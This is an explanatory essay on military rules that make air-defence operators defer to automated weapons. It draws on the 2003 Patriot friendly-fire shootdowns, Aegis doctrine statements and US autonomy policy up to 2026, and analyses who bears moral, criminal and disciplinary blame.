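# Military doctrine that requires operators to defer to automated weapons, and who is to blame for the results

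## Who decides to fire, and what doctrine and rules of engagement are

Many armed forces defend their ships and bases with weapons that find an object on radar, classify it and recommend that the crew fire on it. The crew usually has the formal power to refuse. Under mandated deference, rules, system settings, training or sanctions make refusal practically impossible, whether or not the crew has that formal power. US Patriot missile batteries operated this way when they shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People disagree about who is to blame when the machine is wrong.

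In a hypothetical case, an officer is the operator of an air-defence battery, the person who can accept, delay or stop an automated engagement. Her screen marks a radar track as an incoming missile and shows an engagement recommendation, the system's output that the object is a target and that she should fire on it. To her, the track looks slow for a missile, but her unit has a standing rule that crews trust the system unless they have positive proof of an error. She has only a suspicion, and about fifteen seconds to decide. She lets the engagement go ahead, and the object turns out to be a friendly aircraft.

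She could physically have held fire. Whether it is fair to blame her for firing depends on what kind of rule she was under, who wrote it, what would have happened to her if she had broken it, and how the weapon was set that night.

### How much of the decision the machine takes

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* sets out the Pentagon's categories. A semi-autonomous weapon fires only on a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and engages targets without further human involvement. Academic writers describe a human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" of a supervised one, but these terms match the Pentagon's only roughly.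 Fully autonomous weapons predate the current debate about them. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters on its own.

In approval mode, the weapon holds fire until the operator approves, but in supervision mode it fires unless she stops it. Overriding means keeping a recommended engagement from going ahead. She can do this in approval mode by simply not approving, while in supervision mode she has to reach the right control in time. Anyone who blames her is therefore blaming her for an act in one mode and an omission in the other.

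The operator's role depends on procedure as well as engineering. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", and the drone can run a whole mission by itself. Yet an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. Standard procedure therefore gives the drone less autonomy than it is capable of. Procedure can also reduce the operator's control by turning approval into a formality.

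A US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little if any judgment, but that automation can itself carry human judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes this statement and builds on it to distinguish direct from indirect control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is the trust that people can place in the system's performance because of its design and testing. A rule to trust the system replaces direct control with indirect control, so it is only as good as the testing behind it. Under such a rule, a missile launch still reflects someone's judgment, though perhaps not the operator's.

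### Doctrine, rules, orders, settings and training

An instruction to defer can reach the console in several forms, and they bind in different ways. In the invented case they might look like this:

| Form | What it might be at this console | Who issues it | If the operator departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | A manual that recommends automatic operation against missile raids | Joint and service staffs | No offence in itself, but she will have to give reasons |
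| Rules of engagement | Authority to fire on any track that meets stated criteria, or a duty to | The Secretary of Defense, then commanders at each level below | Disobedience, if the rule is a command and not a permission |
| Specific order | "Engage that track" | A superior on duty | Disobedience, and the superior knows of it at once |
| Technical setting | A launcher left in automatic mode | The commander who picks the mode, from those the designers built | The weapon fires unless she acts; changing the mode without leave may breach an order |
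| Training | Drills in which instructors mark down hesitation | Schools and unit commanders | No offence, but poor marks and perhaps the loss of her post at the console |

Doctrine is an armed force's official guidance on how to fight and how to use its equipment. In the United States, joint doctrine has counted as official advice since 1 January 2019, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, and "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". Under an older version, commanders were to follow doctrine unless they judged that exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. Both versions let the commander depart from doctrine. An operator several ranks down will usually receive the same guidance as a unit procedure or an order, after her commander has decided whether to depart from it.

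Rules of engagement are directives from a competent authority on when, where and against whom force may or must be used. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds that they must always comply with the laws of war. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, says the rules serve policy and operational purposes as well as legal ones. It gives commanders final responsibility for the rules, although lawyers do much of the drafting.

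The American rules are based on the Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, which the Department of Defense (2023) released with redactions after a freedom of information request. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders below them may add measures for their own theatre or mission, but must notify the Secretary when they tighten rules that he has approved. The 2005 rules are still in use, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes them as the backbone reference for US forces.

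Rules of engagement may pass through as many as nine levels of command before they reach a junior soldier, according to a retired general quoted in Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. Each commander's version has to stay within the limits of the version above it. The soldier receives a short list of "shall", "shall not" and "may" statements, which has the force of a lawful order and which nobody at that level explains or defends. This matters for blame because an operator who receives a rule to trust the system, without the reasons for it, cannot tell whether her superiors based it on a thousand successful test firings or on a guess.

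A specific order has the same legal force as a rule of engagement, but the person who gives it, unlike the author of a standing rule, can at least in principle look at the track in question. In the US military, the usual charge for violating either is under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers failure to obey a lawful order and dereliction of duty.

Settings and training carry no such threat and may shape conduct more. An operator cannot disobey a setting, only change it or act against it, if the console allows that and there is time. Training acts earlier, by influencing what she will notice and what will feel like a mistake. Under the US Standing Rules, which the Department of Defense distributes to commanders partly for use in training, unit commanders at all levels must ensure that their people understand when and how to use force in self-defence. Directive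 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, also calls for training, doctrine and tactics for each system (text annotated by Scharre, 2023).

### Self-defence as a duty

Ordinary criminal law permits self-defence but does not require it. US military rules make it a duty for unit commanders, who "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, according to the Department of Defense text. Individual members of the unit may also defend themselves, but their commander can restrict this. The commander's duty extends to other US forces in the vicinity, so the commander of a battery guarding an airfield must also defend the US forces near it.

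The *Operational Law Handbook* explains several features of the rule that favour firing. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. Limits that a commander accepts for the sake of the mission do not affect the duty of self-defence. Forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they are not required to. They may also use more force than the threat involved, up to what a decisive response requires.

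To a commander, firing on a friendly aircraft by mistake can look much easier to defend than failing to fire on a missile. A commander whose battery holds fire against a missile has failed in an obligation, and people may be dead. After the battery fires on a friendly aircraft, the commander can say that the unit did its duty on the facts it had, the most prominent of which was the system's classification. A commander who thinks this way has good reason to want operators who do not hesitate, and to write a local rule telling them not to.

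The duty of self-defence encourages firing, but unlike the local rule, it does not make the machine's classification conclusive. The duty arises only when there is a hostile act or hostile intent, and a friendly aircraft on its way home displays neither. An operator who doubts the classification is disputing that there is a threat, not refusing to defend the unit. The *Operational Law Handbook* also bases the judgment of imminence on all the facts and circumstances known at the time, and a track flying too slowly to be a missile is one of those facts.

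In open war, once the competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, US units may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for hostile conduct. The decision to fire then depends on the target's identity, which the automated system is supposed to establish. Many soldiers still think in terms of self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* attributes this partly to imprecise definitions in the 2005 rules, which have led many to treat self-defence as the legal ground for using force in armed conflict generally. An operator who believes this may feel bound by the duty of self-defence in engagements it was never meant to cover.

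### Doctrine that the ship carries out itself

On some warships, "doctrine" also means the if-then rules that the crew loads into the combat system. One such system is Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system for cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as centralised and automated, built as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". Its radar can follow more than 100 targets at once, more than any crew could assess one by one in a raid, so the crew relies on these rules, called doctrine statements. A simplified, invented example is: if an unidentified track is closing on the ship faster than a set speed and comes within a set range, then assign a missile to it. A statement may lead to a recommendation to the crew or, in the most automated settings, to a launch.

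A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which is not specific to Aegis, likewise describes people inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings. Engineers have designed related ship-defence software to choose the weapon and salvo size based on inputs that include the ship's readiness, its weapon loading and the rules of engagement in force.

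Doctrine in the ordinary sense is advice that a commander may set aside in a given situation, but once a doctrine statement is active, the computer applies it to whatever fits its conditions, including cases the commander never imagined. The commander exercises judgment when approving and activating the statement, perhaps hours before any aircraft appears. The operator's job is to notice unforeseen cases and intervene. If an airliner fits the conditions because the statement's limits were badly chosen, the most consequential human decision was the choice of those limits, and the person at the console may have had no part in it.

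### Blame, guilt and fault

When people ask whether an operator was "responsible", they conflate moral blame, criminal guilt and disciplinary fault. Moral blame is the judgment that someone did wrong and that it reflects badly on them, and it doesn't require a ruling by any institution. Criminal guilt is a court's finding that a person committed a defined offence with the required state of mind. Disciplinary fault is a breach of the service's standards or orders, whether or not harm followed.

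Moral, criminal and disciplinary blame don't always coincide. An operator who has real doubts and a minute to check, but fires because checking is tedious, deserves moral blame even if no prosecutor could establish a crime. One who knows that the track is an airliner and fires anyway is guilty of a crime under any modern code. One who breaks a binding rule by holding fire, and so saves a friendly aircraft, may have committed a disciplinary offence even though most people would want to thank her. That last case is awkward for any force that requires deference to its weapons, because the force would be punishing a choice that everyone, in hindsight, would want the crew to make.

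Someone accused of wrongdoing can also offer a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason to think the act was not wrong, given what could be known. Suppose every available sign pointed to a missile, and the aircraft had a dead transponder (the device that answers a radar's request for identification) and was flying a missile's path. Firing was then a tragic mistake but the right decision. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was wrong. Suppose instead that the display plainly showed the aircraft climbing away, but the operator missed it because her superiors had kept her on watch for thirty hours. Firing was wrong, but she has an excuse. The plea that "the rule was to trust the system" could be either. It justifies her if following the rule was the right thing to do on the evidence. If it was not, the plea at most excuses her. If it does excuse her, somebody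 else may still have to answer for the wrong.

The public often blames the operator before anyone has drawn these distinctions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspaper headlines attributed the accident to human error, although the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water that the operators misjudged.

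## How deference became compulsory in the Patriot batteries of 2003

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. The crews had the formal power to stop both engagements, but it is harder to establish how much of that power they had in practice.

An armed force can compel operators to defer to an automated weapon in four ways. Written rules can require them to fire when the system recommends it, or to accept the system's classification unless they can disprove it. The system can launch by default if they do nothing. Training can teach them to accept recommendations quickly and give them no practice at spotting bad ones. Sanctions and career incentives can make holding fire riskier for them than firing.

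### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 with a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator has to approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only stop a launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer at the main contractor told him the designers had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer would have directed the defence against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gave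 operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

At first the Army directed units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi Scuds, which are crude ballistic missiles. These arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that automatic mode had nearly led crews to fire on friendly aircraft.

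Some of this confidence rested on an inaccurate count of interceptions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, then later cut the figure to 24 warheads destroyed. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional study of the same engagements, found good evidence for four at most.

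The 1991 war had also exposed a software fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, describes a timing error that grew the longer a Patriot's computer ran without a restart. The error led a Patriot to miss a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

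In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the air-defence community about relying on automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. The Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests then showed the system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or unit procedures. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Meanwhile, the Army was teaching operators to trust the system without question, which discouraged them from making the checks the developers were counting on.

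### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had witness statements from British and American personnel.

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair, flying at about 18,000 feet, and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

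The Patriot computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

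The crew then queried the track using IFF (identification friend or foe), which relies on transponders that coalition aircraft carried, and got no reply. The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

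The crew also could not easily ask anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show what other units were seeing. The Board thought that with more information the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

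The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. The Board found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

According to Hawley's 2007 report, the crew had less than ten seconds. A minute would have left them some room to wait, but ten seconds would have left almost none. The Board's figure probably deserves more weight, because it comes from an inquiry into this engagement, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. But his team had read the American inquiry documents, and the two figures may measure different intervals, for example from the first classification or from the last point at which the crew could fire. Whether anyone could fairly have expected the crew to wait is a separate question.

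Soldiers in another Patriot battery heard early rumours that the Tornado's dead crew had caused the accident, and press reports claimed that the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF. The Board concluded that the navigator had not disabled it, either by accident or on purpose.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and damaged its radar, according to a US Central Command statement carried in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had believed they were facing the same kind of missile.

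After the Tornado shootdown, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement. The procedure restored a human decision, but because the system was still in automatic mode, readying a launcher could be enough to fire it.

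Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) sets out Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White. The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because similar radars and software can make the same mistake.

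Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, adds details from unnamed Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). According to his sources, the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery's own position. Crews had been seeing false missile tracks since before the invasion, but this one resembled none of them. Pressing a tab would have shown the operators whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check.

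Hawley gives a different account of the order. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command centre, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired by itself. Riggs's sources also say that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. If they and Hawley are right, the tactical director caused the launch without deciding to fire.

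Accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track and there was no missile. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a missile, found the F/A-18 instead. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so there may never be a firm answer.

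### How well the record documents each channel

Training culture is the best documented of the four. The British Board found that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and listed firing doctrine and training among the causes of the accident. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

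A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, similarly found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low failure rate could lead to deaths.

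The task force judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. Crews therefore had good reason to trust the system to hit a ballistic missile, but that record did not show that it could tell a missile from an aircraft. The task force also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence that a track was hostile.

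An Army Research Laboratory team that included Hawley carried out the most detailed assessment of the operators' role. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked for it in 2004. He was worried by what he called a lack of vigilance among operators and their "absolute trust in automation". He was also worried that two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) had been fratricides, the military term for killing one's own side. In an email he described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

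The team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. It agreed that operators had relied too heavily on automation, but found that they had done what the Army taught and encouraged them to do. It traced the cause to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The team also drew on the Army's board of inquiry, whose reports remain classified. In the passages the team quoted, the board criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training.

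The team recommended that the Army redesign the automation, the operators' role and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire. It also recommended developing more expert crews. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a similar view of the cause. Its *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses Patriot as a case study in how organisational policies and procedures can produce excessive trust in automation.

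These findings are not fully independent. The British Board and the US Army shared information, Army investigators briefed the Defense Science Board, and Hawley's team used the Army's inquiry documents. The British phrase about reacting quickly and engaging early reappears almost word for word in Hawley's 2007 report, which adds that crews were to trust the system "without question". Hawley also had a personal stake, since the shootdowns bore out his 1992 warning. Still, nobody involved in the inquiries seems to have disputed the description of the training, and the Army accepted the criticism of itself despite having every reason to resist it.

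The evidence that the batteries were in automatic mode is strong for the F/A-18 shot down on 2 April and weaker for the Tornado shot down on 23 March. Hawley states that the batteries were in automatic mode on 2 April, and the launch sequence makes little sense otherwise. For 23 March, the Ministry of Defence says that the crew "launched the missile", which could mean that they authorised it in semi-automatic mode or that they let an automatic engagement run. The standby procedure that followed suggests that units had been using automatic mode, but it does not establish how this battery was set.

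There is less evidence of a written rule that required deference, and the public record contains no text that ordered crews to accept the computer's classification. The British Board blamed the rules of engagement for not being robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being misclassified and fired on, but it described them as allowing the battery to fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, likewise told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". A rule that permits firing on a classification does not require it, although US commanders also had a general duty to defend their units. The instruction to trust the system may have appeared in a manual, since the Board discussed it under both firing doctrine and training. Hawley attributes it to organisational culture.

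The record contains almost nothing about sanctions or career incentives. Hawley writes that crews qualified for duty largely by completing rote drills, which encouraged them to master the routine and gave them little reason to question it. None of the public inquiry findings describes an operator who lost a post or was punished for holding fire, or who feared either outcome.

Riggs reports two cases in which crews held fire. Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the second F/A-18 turn into a missile symbol on its screen. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and, according to Riggs's sources, had authority to fire. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The sources believed the tracks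 were friendly aircraft.

These reports rest on unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, Patriot crews could override the system in at least some conditions. Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. Echo's officers had just seen a convincing missile track lead to the death of an American pilot. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the extra time nor an earlier shootdown to warn them. Their battery was isolated, and their training had not prepared them for a false alarm. There is a strong case that they were required to defer, but it rests mainly on their training and working conditions, with little support from any known order or threat.

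### What happened to the crews, the commanders and the doctrine

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence and said that nobody had been charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

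The outcome for the F/A-18 is less clear. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Yet Hawley says an Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal written rebuke, for the tactical director. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the board faulted him for not doing so when, in its view, he had enough evidence. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight bias. There appears to be no public record of whether the Army issued it.

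The Army had trained crews for years to trust the system, but its board recommended reprimanding an officer for not stopping it within seconds. That is the only personal sanction known from either case. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He blamed the Army for not warning Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

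The Army had known something of the problem. According to an internal report that Fort Bliss accidentally posted online in November 2003, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but this information had not reached units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw a battalion officer write daily reports of false tracks. The officer said the reports went to higher command, but Riggs saw no change to the rules of engagement as a result. No public record has emerged of discipline against the commanders who received such reports or those who approved the firing doctrine, the training or the use of automatic mode.

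After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, quickly withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. They could now engage only with specific permission from an Air Force controller, and a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for them to get it. The change effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it fired no more missiles in the campaign. By luck, no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

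The Army later changed the equipment as well. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to query the system's classifications.

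Training changed less than Hawley's team wanted. The Army bought new training equipment but did not adopt the team's proposal to rebuild courses around repeated practice with difficult cases. It also kept moving operators to other posts before they could become expert. When the Army tested software meant to correct the faults of 2003, crews still engaged friendly aircraft too often. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

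## What current doctrine says about overriding, and what crews are reported to do

The public record from 2003 contains no order telling Patriot crews to accept the computer's classification, and no published American policy appears to contain one today. The main policy on autonomous weapons calls for human judgment but does not specify whose or how much, and it does not protect an operator who overrides the computer.

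### Directive 3000.09

The latest public version of that policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its central sentence requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

Designers can satisfy this requirement by building a system that allows human judgment, even if a unit then discourages its operators from exercising it. The sentence also groups commanders with operators, so a commander who selects an automatic mode at dawn could claim to have exercised the required judgment for the whole day. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined.

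Other clauses require operators to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand a system's limitations in realistic conditions. The display must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take on its own.

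The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have met only some of these requirements. Their crews could stop an engagement, as the directive expects of an operator-supervised weapon, but their training had not prepared them for false alarms. On paper, the current policy addresses that gap in training, which is the best-documented source of deference in 2003.

The policy requires less senior review of the weapons whose crews have the least time to act. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, but not from the rules on testing and training. Patriot and Aegis both seem to qualify for the exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other autonomous weapons in cases of urgent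 military need.

The directive also allows for some unintended engagements. It instructs the services to reduce them to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. A commander could cite that passage to defend a rule to trust the system, arguing that more lives would be lost to hesitation than to misclassification. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the clauses on judgment, but it would not plainly breach them.

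In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and it permits fully autonomous weapons. The official also says that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This exposes the operator to blame, but the official does not say what power the operator has to refuse.

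### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers.

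The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable but does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Switching a weapon off after it had hit people by mistake would arguably count as corrective action.

The memorandum also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats this as part of a general accountability regime for military AI. But the clause is narrower. It lists obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention attacks on the wrong target.

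A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks if the revision curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. His first question was how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including cases that begin with a targeting recommendation from AI software. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

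No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans for a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems but does not mention a revision. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the text without publishing it.

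### The defence bill for 2027

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, weapons would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Each system would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that permits manual control. The draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

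The records would probably matter more for questions of blame than the wording on judgment. The Patriot battalion involved in the F/A-18 shootdown reportedly had no working data recorders. A record of what the system recommended and why would help an inquiry judge the operator's choice on the information she had. The repository might also include cases in which an operator held fire and turned out to be right, but none of the provisions Liang describes would protect that operator from discipline.

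The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would go further in one respect by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive currently applies only to weapons, which arguably leaves out software that just produces a list of targets. CSIS argues that people still read the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as covering drones and munitions, although the software commanding them may increasingly make the lethal decision. An analyst who approves whatever such software recommends may be deferring as completely as any Patriot crew.

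As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate committee based its AI provisions, is in line to chair that committee from January 2027, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

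### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A separate document on joint targeting sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but unpublished, and Bloomberg described it in a June report that NDTV carried.

According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action. It envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For an operator, this resembles moving from approving each action to supervising the system. The chapter also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

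The same publication warns forces against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting says that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

The passages Bloomberg quotes about AI initiating actions are forecasts, and none orders an operator to defer. But the warning against over-reliance would be little help to an operator at the console. The doctrine says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also says that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it. An operator who takes both points seriously still does not know how much doubt would justify a delay.

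When Bloomberg asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with Aegis in its most automated settings, unless the official was excluding older systems that follow fixed rules. The official also did not explain which decisions count as critical, or what the human in the loop can do.

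### Allied policies and the UN talks

The policies of America's allies are no more specific about overriding. The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's AI principles of 2021 call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Australia told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", which combines human decisions in design, testing, training, mission planning and use.

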